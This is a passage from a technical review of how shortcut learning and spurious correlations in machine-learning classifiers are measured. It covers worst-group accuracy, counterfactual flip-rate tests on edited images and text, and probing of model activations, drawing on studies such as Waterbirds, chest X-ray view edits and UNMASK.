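Which group does worst can also change from one evaluation to the next. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) reports this for a related measure, how often a set of candidate labels includes the right one. When each group had its own threshold for including a label, the group that most often came last did so in only 30–41% of evaluations, compared with the 25% expected for four evenly matched groups.

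One remedy is to choose the group in advance. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) also reports accuracy in the group with the fewest training examples, and this group is the same for every model tested. When testers must search many groups, *meval* (2025), a statistical toolbox, lets them set a minimum group size and attaches a confidence interval to each result. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) compares each subgroup with all the other patients and requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows.

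### Which shortcut is responsible?

When there are several shortcuts, the worst group is often the one in which they all mislead, as in the pictures of urban and country cars. That group's accuracy alone doesn't show which shortcut causes the errors. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) finds the worst group for each attribute separately and averages the scores. This helps only if the separate scores are published too, because scores of 90% and 50% have the same average as two scores of 70%.

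Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, built a dataset of handwritten digits with seven spurious features, including background colour, texture and the digit's position. Each feature has ten possible values, which allows ten million combinations, far too many to test one by one. So for each feature, they compared accuracy on images where the feature had its usual value for that digit with accuracy on all other images.

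They then gave the repair methods labels for one feature at a time. Upweighting and group DRO reduced the difference for the labelled feature but left large differences for the other features. On a test where none of the features predicted the digit, group DRO averaged 27.2% accuracy and upweighting 30.1%, compared with 42.0% for a network with no repair. On CelebA, where they considered only one spurious feature, both methods had beaten standard training by at least 7 points.

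A model can score low on its worst group for reasons other than a shortcut. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, measured how much shortcuts contribute to the difficulty of several benchmarks. They trained one model normally and another with extra weight on small groups, which discourages it from using the spurious feature. Their measure, K, is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that the reweighted model assigns to the right labels in the worst group to the probability that the standard model assigns to them.

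K was 2.39 for CelebA and 1.32 for Waterbirds, but −0.15 for MultiNLI and −0.47 for NICO++, a dataset of objects photographed in different settings. Some groups in NICO++ have no training images, so a model may do badly on them because it has never seen anything similar. Last-layer retraining was the best method on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++. K would also be low if reweighting failed to weaken a shortcut, but Bell and colleagues got almost identical results when they used group DRO instead of reweighting.

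### Moving errors from one group to another

Worst-group accuracy can rise without any change in how the model uses the background. Suppose a bird classifier correctly classifies 60% of waterbirds on land and 92% of landbirds on water. Its developer lowers the score a picture needs to count as a waterbird, and the figures become 78% and 80%. Worst-group accuracy has risen by 18 points, but the background still affects the score as much as before.

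Something similar probably happened in one of Yang and colleagues' experiments on CelebA. They resampled the training photographs so that blond and non-blond people were equally common, without using any information about gender, the spurious feature. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.6% to 74.1%. But about 94% of the blond people were women, and resampling by hair colour did not change that. The most likely explanation is that the model answered "blond" more often, which would improve its accuracy on blond men even if it relied on gender as much as before.

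Yang and colleagues found that rebalancing the last layer helped more on datasets where the main problem was unequal class sizes than on those where it was spurious correlations. Since Waterbirds and CelebA have both problems, a gain on either dataset could come from correcting for unequal class sizes.

The gain can also come with lower precision, the share of the model's "blond" answers that are correct. Worst-group accuracy doesn't measure this, because it is based on the share of each group that the model classifies correctly. In a hypothetical sample of 10,000 men, 200 are blond, about the same proportion as in CelebA. A model that finds 40% of them and mislabels 1% of the others has a precision of 45%. If the model answers "blond" more readily, so that it finds 85% but mislabels 8% of the others, precision falls to 18%. Yang and colleagues observed a strong negative relationship between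 worst-group accuracy and worst-case precision, and warn that this matters in uses such as medical diagnosis.

Shrestha and colleagues saw a similar trade-off on CelebA, where improvements for blond people came with losses for everyone else. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) criticises a more extreme version called levelling down, in which developers achieve equality partly by making a model worse for the groups it served best. This can improve a measure of the gap between groups, since a gap between 95% and 70% accuracy closes if the higher figure falls to 70%. Worst-group accuracy would not improve in that case, but it would rise if both groups ended at 71%, even though one of them had lost 24 points.

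### Choosing models by their worst group

Researchers often use worst-group accuracy to select models as well as to judge them. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses it to select the final version of every method it compares, including methods designed to work without group labels. This makes the comparison fair, but the results show what each method can achieve when developers already know the groups and can tune for them.

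Shrestha and colleagues tested how much the selection rule matters. They trained each method with nine combinations of settings and chose among them using different group weightings, from one that favoured rare groups to one that exaggerated the training proportions. With upweighting and group DRO, accuracy on blond men varied widely depending on the weighting. Another method, run with its published setting, scored 86% on blond men but poorly on the other groups.

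### Groups that miss the cause

A difference in accuracy between two groups can come from a feature that isn't used to define them. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a chest X-ray model that did better on one sex than the other. Rebalancing the data by sex did not help. Later work found that the model was using chest drains and ECG wires as signs of disease, and that these were not equally common in men and women. Once the test data were balanced for drains and wires, the model did equally well on both sexes.

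Alloula and colleagues recreated this situation in four datasets. In their X-ray version, the label was fluid around the lungs and the spurious feature was a pacemaker. The presence of a pacemaker matched the label for 95% of one sex and 80% of the other. They trained 306 models, using four repairs and many ways of defining the groups. The table shows average results for group DRO and resampling, where "second attribute" means sex in the X-ray data and the corresponding attribute in the other datasets.

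| Groups used for the repair | Lower of the two accuracies across the second attribute |
|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 70.5% |
| Second attribute | 69.4% |
| Second attribute and label | 69.9% |
| Spurious feature and label | 77.9% |
| All three | 79.2% |
| Random groups | 69.3% |

Grouping patients by pacemaker and diagnosis was a better way to improve results for the worse-served sex than grouping them by sex. The two sexes were already equally common, so sampling them equally still left the pacemaker pointing to the right label in 87.5% of cases. With groups based on pacemaker and diagnosis, the repair could sample cases where the pacemaker pointed to the wrong label as often as cases where it pointed to the right one.

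The small drops below 70.5% are within the variation between training runs, so this table is better evidence of no benefit than of harm. However, grouping by the second attribute alone worsened overall performance in 10 of 16 experiments. Group labels did not have to be perfect, since the lower accuracy was still 74.1% when half of the labels for the spurious feature and diagnosis were noisy.

### How much a large gain proves

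Even with the right groups and plenty of data, a model can be equally accurate across groups while the background still affects its answers. Suppose 100 birds are each pictured once on water and once on land, and the model gets 90 right on each background but makes its mistakes on different birds. Worst-group accuracy is 90%, with no gap between groups, yet swapping the backgrounds changes the answer for 20 birds. If the mistakes had fallen on the same ten birds, accuracy would be the same but swapping would change nothing.

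Group accuracies can still bound this effect. Let a and b be the accuracies for one kind of bird on the two backgrounds. If there are only two possible answers and the birds on each background are comparable, swapping the background changes between |a − b| and (1 − a) + (1 − b) of the predictions.

These limits are informative for Sagawa and colleagues' tuned networks on Waterbirds. The standard network's worst-group accuracy was 63.7%, but its average was 97.0%, so it made few errors in the other groups. Even if all of those errors were on the same kind of bird against its usual background, the network would still have got at least 88% of those pictures right. Changing the background must therefore have changed at least about a quarter of its answers for that kind of bird. After group DRO, accuracy was at least 91.4% in every group, so changing the background could change at most about 17%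 of the answers for either kind of bird.

Sampling error makes both limits approximate, but a gain this large is good evidence that the network's answers depended less on the background. A rise to 80% would not have been enough, because the background could still have changed up to 40% of the answers.

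## Counterfactual tests: changing only the suspect feature

Group accuracies only set limits on how often a background changes a model's answers. Testers who can edit the pictures can measure this directly with a counterfactual test. For example, they replace the water behind a bird with land, leave everything else alone, and run the model on both versions. The flip rate is the share of predictions that differ between the originals and the edited copies. ImageNet-W applies the same idea by adding a watermark to ordinary photographs.

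Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give a formal version. They write X(z) for the input that would have existed if the suspect feature had taken the value z, with all else unchanged. A model f is counterfactually invariant to the feature if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for every pair of values z and z′

except perhaps on inputs that have zero probability. One of their examples is a program that judges whether a restaurant review is positive. Changing "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" should not change its answer.

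### Flip rates and accuracy

In the two-cue example, the background points to the right label in 95% of pictures and the bird's shape in 90%. A classifier that always follows the background changes its answer whenever the background changes, so its flip rate is 100%, while one that always follows the shape has a flip rate of 0%.

For a case in between, suppose the bird's shape always gives the correct label in the 80% of pictures that show the bird clearly, and does no better than a coin toss in the other 20%. Shape still gives the correct label 90% of the time overall. A third classifier can tell clear pictures from unclear ones, and uses the background only in the unclear ones.

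| Classifier | Accuracy | Flip rate | Accuracy if the correlation reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the background | 95% | 100% | 5% |
| Uses the background only for unclear birds | 99% | 20% | 81% |
| Always follows the shape | 90% | 0% | 90% |

The classifier that is most accurate on ordinary data still relies on the background for a fifth of its answers. If a developer started with the shape-only classifier and ended with this one, accuracy would rise by nine points because the model had learned a shortcut.

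The flip rate misses score changes that don't change the model's answer. The duck that scored 5 on water and 1 on land doesn't count as a flip, although the background changed its score by 4 points. Testers therefore often also report the average change in the model's probabilities.

A useless model can also have a low flip rate, since one that always answers "landbird" never changes its answer. When Veitch and colleagues penalised a language model too heavily for sensitivity to negation words, it gave the same answer to every input, and its worst-group accuracy fell to zero.

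*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Artzi and colleagues, 2020) describes contrast sets, which are small groups of similar examples that experts make by slightly altering a test item and labelling each new version. A model passes a set only if it gets every version right. A model that is right on 90% of items, with independent errors, would pass only about 66% of sets of four. Many of the alterations change the right answer, and a model that gives the same answer to every version would fail any set that includes one of these.

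### What ordinary data cannot show

Veitch and colleagues point out that counterfactual invariance cannot be checked from ordinary data. A collection of photographs, for example, never shows the same bird at the same moment on two different backgrounds. They instead worked out what pattern an invariant model should produce in such data, and found that this pattern depends on how the data arose.

Sometimes the label causes the input, as when a film's star rating shapes the text of a review. The model's outputs should then have the same distribution for every value of the suspect feature among examples with the same label. In other cases the input causes the label, as when readers vote on whether a review is helpful. If a hidden common cause also links the label to the suspect feature, the outputs should have the same distribution for every value of the feature when examples with all labels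 are pooled.

Every invariant model produces the right pattern, but so do some models that are not invariant. One example is the classifier that got 90 of 100 birds right on each background but made its mistakes on different birds. Its answers have the same distribution on land and water, yet swapping the backgrounds changes 20 of them. More data would not reveal this dependence on background, because the two distributions are the same.

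Veitch and colleagues used these patterns as training penalties and checked the results with edits. In Amazon clothing reviews, they planted a marker linked to the rating by altering common words, for example changing "the" to "thexxxxx". They could then switch the marker without changing anything else. A penalty that matched the causal structure of the data cut the flip rate to 1.4% with little effect on ordinary accuracy, while the penalty for the other causal structure got it no lower than 2.8%.

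A second experiment swapped positive and negative adjectives in real reviews to test whether this changed a model's guess about the product type. The swaps revealed that a penalty mismatched to the data's causal structure made the model more sensitive to sentiment than it had been without any penalty. A developer can't always tell from the data which causal structure is correct, so a repair that forces the model's outputs to match across groups may leave it more reliant on the shortcut.

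Complete invariance is not always the right goal either. Enthusiastic reviewers may write longer and more detailed reviews, which readers find more helpful. A model that is invariant to sentiment has to ignore how detailed a review is, because a change in sentiment would have changed the level of detail. This holds even if detail would help to predict helpfulness in every setting. A flip rate of zero is the right target only when the developer has decided that neither the feature nor its effects should influence the prediction.

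### Two views of the same chest

Cutting and pasting can't make an existing scan look as if it came from a different hospital or X-ray machine. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) built an image generator that redraws a scan as it might have looked under other conditions. They used it to test classifiers that detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs.

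The suspect feature was the view. In a PA view, the beam passes from the patient's back to the front, usually while the patient stands. In an AP view, it passes from front to back, often because the patient is too ill to stand. From one large collection of scans, the researchers drew ten training sets, each with a stronger link between view and effusion than the last. In the least biased set, 17.9% of PA scans and 9.9% of AP scans showed effusion. In the most biased set, the figures were 81.0% and 0.6%.

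The researchers trained classifiers on each set, then had the generator change the view of every test scan. The flip rate rose from 11% at the lowest level of bias to 47% at the highest, while the area under the curve (AUC) on real scans stayed between 0.72 and 0.84. The same generator edited the scans for all the classifiers, so general flaws in its edits are unlikely to explain the rise.

The AUC fell as the bias grew, but a developer with a single model and a score of 0.72 could not have told whether the cause was a shortcut or simply a hard task. A test set with the same bias as the training data might have hidden the problem entirely. In the most biased training set, a rule that used only the view would have an AUC of about 0.96.

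Xing and colleagues also tried to repair the flaw by adding edited copies of the training scans, with the view changed and the label kept, so that the view no longer helped to predict effusion. In separate runs, they compared this method with duplicating scans from the rare combinations of view and diagnosis, and with applying standard distortions such as cropping and rotation. The table shows the results at the strongest level of bias.

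| Repair | AUC on real scans | AUC on edited scans | Flip rate | Gap in AUC between views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.703 | 0.531 | 59.3% | 0.084 |
| Duplicating rare combinations | 0.734 | 0.581 | 46.8% | 0.030 |
| Standard distortions | 0.714 | 0.528 | 65.5% | 0.036 |
| Adding edited scans | 0.712 | 0.683 | 11.5% | 0.071 |

Duplication had the best AUC on real scans and the smallest gap between the two views, so a developer who judged the repairs by overall performance or by subgroups would have chosen it. Yet changing the view still changed nearly half of the repaired model's answers. The differences in AUC are small compared with the variation between runs. The unrepaired model's flip rate also varied, with a standard deviation of about 20 points, but the drop to 11.5% is much larger.

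Flip rates from different models are not perfectly comparable, because they depend on each model's cut-off between two answers. At the lowest level of bias, duplicating rare combinations raised the flip rate from 7.0% to 21.4%. Only about 13% of the scans in that training set showed effusion, so the unrepaired classifier may have labelled almost every scan healthy, with few scores close enough to the cut-off for the answer to flip. Duplication could have moved more scores towards the cut-off without increasing the classifier's reliance on the view.

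### Separate generators for training and auditing

The edited scans in the audit came from a different version of the generator than the ones in the training data. Image generators tend to leave traces, such as slightly smoothed textures or a characteristic way of redrawing the shoulder blades. A classifier trained on edited scans with unchanged labels can learn to ignore that generator's changes. If the audit had used the same version, the classifier would have passed because it had seen such edits before, even if a real change of view still altered its answers.

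The separation in this study was only partial. Both versions adapt a pretrained image model to the new scans, and they differ mainly in whether the part that encodes and redraws the image was also retrained. They probably share a pretrained model, so they may share some of its biases. The improvement also appears mainly on generated images. On real scans, the repaired classifier's AUC was about the same as before, and the gap between views had hardly narrowed. Testing the classifier on real scans in which view and diagnosis were unrelated would provide independent evidence.

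### Finding and testing shortcuts in text

The X-ray researchers knew which feature to change because they had created the correlation themselves. *UNMASK* describes an automated process that looks for candidate features in a text dataset, tests whether a trained model uses them and then tries to remove them. Its main experiment uses MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which a pair is labeled "entailment" if the second sentence follows from the first.

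1. **Proposing candidates.** A language model, GPT-4o, reads batches of training examples without their labels and suggests superficial patterns, such as a negation word in the second sentence. It writes each pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any example. This produced 625 candidates.
2. **Checking the data.** The process removes duplicates, repairs or discards faulty code and merges patterns that pick out the same examples, which left 172. It then keeps patterns that correlate with a label in one part of the data and again in another part. The researchers took the ten that scored best on a mix of strength, frequency and precision.
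3. **Screening the model.** For each pattern, the process looks at examples in which the pattern is present but the linked label is wrong. A model that uses the pattern should choose that label unusually often. All ten patterns passed this screen on both models.
4. **Editing the text.** GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the relationship between the sentences. The pattern's own code checks that it is gone, and a second language model works out the label of the new version without being told the original one.
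5. **Measuring the effect.** A pattern counts as used if removing it lowers the model's probability for the linked label by more than three points on average, and the drop is statistically significant.

BERT used nine of the ten patterns, and RoBERTa, a similar language model with more extensive pretraining, used six. The table shows five of the patterns, with changes in probability for BERT. An odds ratio of 3 means that the odds of the linked label are three times as high when the pattern is present.

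| Pattern | Linked label | Odds ratio | Change after removal, in points | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Both |
| Second sentence much longer than the first | Neither | 3.26 | −11.1 | Both |
| Negation word in the second sentence | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Both |
| "And" or "but" in the first, "never" or "always" in the second | Contradiction | 3.35 | −6.7 | BERT only |
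| "Always" or "every" in the first, "never" or "no" in the second | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | Neither |

The last pattern has the strongest correlation of the ten, but the test could not settle whether either model uses it. The test rested on only 27 pairs of texts and would have detected an effect of the observed size only about a third of the time. Removing the pattern lowered BERT's probability by more, on average, than removing the one above it, which did count as used. The researchers nevertheless classify the last pattern as unused by either model, and take this as evidence that a strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it. That general point is right, but the three patterns that only BERT used are better evidence for it.

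### Sentiment, toxicity and what counts as spurious

The researchers ran the same process on film reviews that a model had to classify as positive or negative. It found ten strongly correlated patterns in each of two datasets, nearly all of them lists of words such as "superb" or "awful". The researchers had enough examples to test five patterns in one dataset and eight in the other. The model did not count as using any of them, and removing them changed its probabilities by less than one point on average.

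This is partly reassuring, because words like "awful" are relevant to the task and a good test should not report them as shortcuts. But it doesn't show that the model ignores these words. The edits had to keep the review just as negative, so a model that relied on "awful" could rely on whatever replaced it. The result also comes from a single training run of BERT.

On CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, removing the patterns lowered the predicted probability of "toxic" by 24 to 67 points. Six of the ten patterns involved words for religious, racial or other groups, which should not make a comment toxic. The pattern with the largest effect was insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Both models clearly responded to these, but insults are arguably part of what makes a comment toxic. A counterfactual test can show that a model uses a feature, but people still have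 to judge whether using that feature is a flaw.

*UNMASK* then used the patterns to define groups for several repairs. With one of them, product of experts, using these patterns instead of those found by three simpler methods shifted errors from non-toxic to toxic comments on CivilComments. For all eight identities in the dataset, accuracy was higher on non-toxic comments, by up to 6.1 points, and lower on toxic comments, by up to 5.9 points. People who mention their religion would face fewer false alarms, but more abuse aimed at them would get through. Average accuracy across the sixteen groups differed by less than 0.6 points, so the average alone would not have revealed this shift.

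On MultiNLI, four repairs reduced BERT's response to the removal of the patterns by 52% to 62%, so a good part of the reliance remained. The size of the reduction also did not match the change in errors. Retraining the last layer reduced the response by 62%, but worst-group accuracy fell from 62.1% to 37.9%. Product of experts reduced it by less, 52% on average, but raised worst-group accuracy to 71.3%. A model can become less sensitive to a pattern simply because it has become less sensitive to the text in general, including the parts that matter.

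### What else an edit changes

A counterfactual test depends on edits that remove the suspect pattern without changing the correct label. A reviewer checked 100 of the rewritten texts that had passed the automated checks. The pattern was gone in 98, and the original label still applied in 94. Five of the six texts whose label no longer applied were among the 50 from MultiNLI. In those five, an entailment or a contradiction had shifted towards "neither", for example because "never" had become "rarely".

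A 10% error rate in the MultiNLI edits matters because the effects in the test are also small. Suppose a perfect model uses no shortcuts and is certain of every answer. If one edit in ten turns a contradiction into an unrelated pair, the model correctly lowers its probability of contradiction from 100% to 0% on those pairs, for an average drop of 10 points. Most of the measured drops were between 7 and 15 points. Real models are less certain and the five failures were borderline, so faulty edits probably explain only part of the effect. For the three patterns that only BERT used, RoBERTa provides direct evidence against this explanation, because its probabilities barely moved on the same edits.

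Edits can also change too little. In one of the paper's examples, the original sentence said that "neither" kind of temple could take a certain form because "no one" knew the style. GPT-4o changed this to say that the temples "cannot" take that form because the style is "unknown". The code that checks for negation searches for a fixed list of words that includes "can't" but not "cannot", so it counted the new sentence as free of negation. If a model relies on negation in general, a test that uses edits like this one will underestimate that reliance.

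The same edit removed four patterns at once, because they all occurred in that pair of sentences. The researchers normally removed overlapping patterns together, so a drop in probability can't be attributed to any one of them. On CivilComments, they also removed one pattern at a time while keeping the others. One of the ten patterns, the use of interjections, then no longer had a significant effect on BERT.

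Generated images raise the same worries. Xing and colleagues used separate classifiers to check what their generator had altered. When it changed the view, the view classifier detected the new view in 99.6% of scans, but the effusion classifier's output matched the original diagnosis in only 72.6%. After edits to the patient's apparent sex, it matched in 80.7%. The effusion classifier also makes mistakes on real scans, so only the difference between 72.6% and 80.7% suggests damage from the edits. Some view edits may have added or removed visible fluid, and a diagnosis that changes for that reason is not evidence of a shortcut.

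The measured success rate also depends on which classifier is used to check the edits. Across six classifiers, the success rate for the same set of edits meant to add or remove effusion ranged from 32.0% to 47.2%. The best generator was largely the same across classifiers, so comparisons between methods are safer than any single figure.

*Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) uses real photographs instead of edited ones, partly because a corrupted image is unlike anything in the training data. It sorts the photographs in each class by how strongly a spurious cue is present, then compares accuracy at the two ends of the ranking, for example on otters in water and otters on land. All 89 models tested did worse when the usual cues were missing. However, the two ends show different otters, and those on land may also be further away or partly hidden by grass. The comparison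 therefore loses the main advantage of a counterfactual test, which is that only the suspect feature changes.

### Features that nobody suspected

A counterfactual test covers only the feature the tester chose to change, so a model can pass a test for backgrounds while relying on a watermark. Small classes make unexpected shortcuts more likely. Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, consider an irrelevant feature that is present in half of all examples. The probability that it has the same value in all n examples of a rare class is 2¹⁻ⁿ. With ten examples this is about 0.2%, so if images have 1,000 such features, about two of them will have the same value throughout the class by chance.

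Counterfactual knowledge distillation, one of the repairs that Delzer and Bender compared, searches for any small edit that changes the model's answer. A teacher then checks whether the true label has changed too, so nobody has to identify the shortcut beforehand. In a smile-detection task with 100 smiling faces and 1,000 non-smiling ones, this method raised the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of smiles found, from 77.6% to 89.6%.

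This is only a partial answer. The search can find only changes that the image generator can draw, and it may keep finding the easiest one. The teacher also has to be right, and here too the teacher was a classifier used in place of a human expert.

### When edited training data strengthens a shortcut

Training on edited examples worked well for the X-ray classifiers, where the edits changed the spurious feature and kept the label. To create counterfactually augmented data, people instead make the smallest change to a text that gives it a different label. The hope is that the parts they changed are the ones that matter, and that the parts they left alone will stop predicting the label because they now appear equally often with both labels.

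Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, show the weakness in this reasoning. Suppose the first sentence mentions two children eating pizza and the second says that the two children are eating something. An editor can create a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking" in the second sentence. The word "two" now appears with both labels, as a spurious feature would, so a model can learn that numbers don't matter. It may then miss the contradiction when the second sentence mentions three children.

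They prove a version of this for linear models in which the intended and spurious features are equally strong. If the edited features carry less than about 77% of the intended signal, measured by its squared strength, training on the edits gives a worse model than training without them. Experiments with the language model RoBERTa showed the same problem. After training on edits that only inserted words, it scored 79.3% on new edits of that kind but 55.0% on edits that involved negation. After training on the same amount of ordinary data, it scored 74.9% on the insertions and 69.3% on the negations.

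The edits can also strengthen an existing shortcut. When people turned sentences into contradictions, they often added a word like "not", which made negation an even better clue to contradiction. Joshi and He ran two tests on sentences that contained a negation but were not contradictions. Models trained on edited data were less accurate than models trained on ordinary data on both tests (49.6% versus 57.5%, and 55.7% versus 63.3%), though the results varied by several points between runs.

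In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) similarly found that edited examples were no more useful for training than the same number of ordinary ones, and could make models less robust on difficult tests. They still considered such examples useful for evaluation. *UNMASK* cites Joshi and He's work as a reason for using its own edited texts only for testing.

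### Control edits

If every edit has side effects, testers need to know how often a model changes its answer because of them alone. They can measure this with control edits, which alter the input in a similar way but leave the suspect feature unchanged. The invented figures below show how control edits change the interpretation of a test.

| Model | Flip rate, background changed | Flip rate, control edit | Difference, in points |
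|---|---|---|---|
| Before any repair | 40% | 10% | 30 |
| After repair A | 12% | 10% | 2 |
| After repair B | 24% | 6% | 18 |

Repair A nearly eliminates the response to the background and leaves the model's general sensitivity unchanged. Repair B makes the model 40% less likely to change its answer for any reason. This lowers its flip rate, but changing the background is still four times as likely as the control edit to change an answer, as it was before the repair. Without the last two columns, repair B would appear to have partly removed the shortcut. The subtraction is only approximate, since an edit's side effects may also cancel a flip that the background would have caused.

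In the X-ray study, the controls were mirror images, small shifts and changes of brightness or colour. The flip rate for these stayed flat as the bias grew, while the flip rate for changed views rose. This rules out that the biased classifiers were simply more fragile. The classifiers may still have been reacting to traces left by the generator, because the control scans had not passed through it. A closer control would have the generator redraw each scan with the view unchanged.

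For text, one option is to have the same language model make an edit without telling it which feature is suspect. *RewardExplainer* (2026), a study of reward models, which score the answers of other AI systems, uses such untargeted edits as a baseline for judging the quality of targeted ones. Two separate language models act as judges so that the result doesn't depend on just one.

*RATE* (2024) controls for the side effects of rewriting. When a language model rewrites an answer to change its sentiment, it also tends to tidy the grammar and alter the tone. The method therefore rewrites the answer a second time to restore the original sentiment, and compares the two rewrites. Suppose a reward model gives a cheerful answer a score of 0.80, a gloomy rewrite 0.60, and a second rewrite that is cheerful again 0.70. Comparing the original with the gloomy rewrite puts the effect of sentiment at 0.20.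 But the two cheerful versions differ by 0.10, which must come from the rewriting, so comparing the two rewrites gives a better estimate, 0.10.

This correction works if both rewrites have similar side effects. It would fail if, for example, the language model made answers longer whenever it made them cheerful. Testers can check for a side effect like this by measuring length in both versions, but only if they already suspect it.

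## Evidence from inside the model

Counterfactual tests compare a model's outputs. Researchers can also examine its activations to test whether they still encode the suspect feature and whether the output relies on it. After a repair, the two results often differ.

### Word vectors that passed their test

A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word. Words used in similar ways have similar vectors. Vectors trained on ordinary text pick up stereotypes. One well-known set completed the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker".

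Researchers measured a word's gender bias by how far its vector w points along the line from "she" to "he":

bias(w) = w · (he − she)

A word has zero measured gender bias when its vector is equally similar to those for "he" and "she". One repair, Hard-Debiased, edits existing vectors to remove the gender direction from every word except those gendered by definition, such as "mother". Another, GN-GloVe, trains new vectors, pushing gender information into a single coordinate that users can then drop. Both greatly reduced the measured bias.

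Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, checked whether gender could still be recovered from the repaired vectors. They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words, as measured by the vectors before repair, and had a clustering algorithm sort them into two groups without gender labels. They also trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 strongly biased words and tested it on 4,000 others.

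| Repair | Clusters that match the original bias, without → with repair | Classifier accuracy, without → with repair |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-Debiased | 99.9% → 92.5% | 98.3% → 88.9% |
| GN-GloVe | 100% → 85.6% | 98.7% → 96.5% |

The repairs changed each word's position relative to "he" and "she" but left most words as close to each other as before. "Nurse" was no longer closer to explicitly feminine words, but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". These experiments used the most biased words, so gender would probably be harder to recover from typical words.

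Word vectors don't make predictions by themselves, so reliance can't be measured until someone builds a program that uses them. Gonen and Goldberg worry about that later program. For example, a classifier that screens résumés could learn to favour men from stereotyped words, even without being given the applicants' gender. What the vectors encode therefore matters in itself if other people will reuse them.

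### Reading a shortcut from a repaired classifier

A finished classifier produces answers, so researchers can compare what it encodes with the errors it makes. The usual tool is a probe, which they train on the frozen model's activations at one layer.

In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) probed versions of BERT that judged whether one sentence follows from another. The shortcut they studied was word overlap. They measured errors on the HANS examples where every word of the second sentence appears in the first but the second doesn't follow.

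Probe accuracy alone is a crude measure, because a probe with enough training data may learn to work out a feature that the activations barely express. They therefore also measured how quickly the probe learns. Imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the activations, while only the sender knows which examples contain the feature. The sender transmits these yes-or-no labels in batches:

1. The first batch costs one bit per label, since the receiver can only guess.
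2. Both sides train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. The probe predicts the next batch. Each label now costs −log₂(p) bits, where p is the probability the probe gave to the correct label. At 90%, this is about 0.15 bits.
4. They retrain the probe on the larger set and continue.

compression = bits needed without a probe ÷ bits needed with it

If a feature is easy to read, the probe predicts well after a few batches and compression is high. With 18,542 examples, a compression of 3.2 means a code length of about 5,800 bits, and 4.8 means about 3,900.

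| Version of BERT | Accuracy on conflicting examples | Probe accuracy | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | – | 59.7% | 1.4 |
| Pretrained only | – | 77.4% | 1.9 |
| Ordinary training on the task | 38.9% | 88.8% | 3.2 |
| Confidence regularization | 53.2% | 92.3% | 4.6 |
| Product of experts (best version) | 73.1% | 92.0% | 4.2 |
| Debiased focal loss (best version) | 75.3% | 93.6% | 4.8 |

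Debiased focal loss gives less weight to training examples that a deliberately weak model gets right. It nearly doubled accuracy on the conflicting examples and also made the overlap easier to read from the activations. All eight repaired versions on this dataset had higher compression than the unrepaired one.

Word overlap correlates with the answer "yes", so a probe for overlap might partly have been detecting the model's answer. Mendelson and Belinkov repeated the analysis within each label and saw the same trends. Strengthening the repair increased compression further, while compression for nine unrelated linguistic properties hardly changed.

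The pattern does not always hold. On SNLI, one repair raised accuracy on conflicting examples from 48.4% to 62.0% but lowered compression from 4.6 to 4.2. Another raised accuracy to 55.7% and lowered compression to 4.1. Across repairs, robustness and compression were positively correlated in six of seven comparisons. In the seventh, which involved negation words in MultiNLI, some repairs raised compression without improving accuracy on hard examples. Each comparison covered only six to eight models, and none of the correlations would be significant at the usual 5% level.

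One plausible explanation for the rise is that, to check word order when all the words match, a model needs some internal signal that they match. A developer who rejected models with high compression would have rejected the one that made the fewest overlap errors.

### Encoding without use

If a model's output depends on a feature, its activations must carry information about that feature. If the activations carried none, that would prove the model doesn't rely on the feature. But activations can also carry information about a feature that the model doesn't rely on, as the last-layer repair of the bird classifier showed.

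Kirichenko and colleagues also found networks that encoded the intended feature without using it. Each image showed a handwritten 0 or 1 above a picture of a coat or a dress. The task was to classify the clothing, but in training each digit always appeared with the same type of clothing. The networks scored 0% on their worst combination of digit and clothing, so they relied entirely on the digit. Yet a new last layer, trained on balanced examples, could classify the clothing accurately from the same activations. A probe would therefore have detected the type of clothing even though the original networks didn't use it.

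*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work on the same gap in medicine. In that work, clinical models often encoded a patient's age or sex, but this did not always lead to unfair predictions.

Probes can also detect a feature that the model doesn't encode separately. In the Waterbirds training set, if a network perfectly recognised the type of bird and discarded everything else, a probe could still guess the background correctly 95% of the time, because bird type predicts background. The probe needs examples in which the two are unrelated.

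### How far the last layer can go

Last-layer retraining works well when different activations encode the intended and spurious features. Kirichenko and colleagues also tried it on images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. An ordinary ImageNet network classified these images by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on pictures with repainted textures raised this to 34.0%, and training a whole network on such pictures raised it to 81.4%. Retraining the last layer made the network rely more on shape, but most of the increase achieved by training the whole network required different features.

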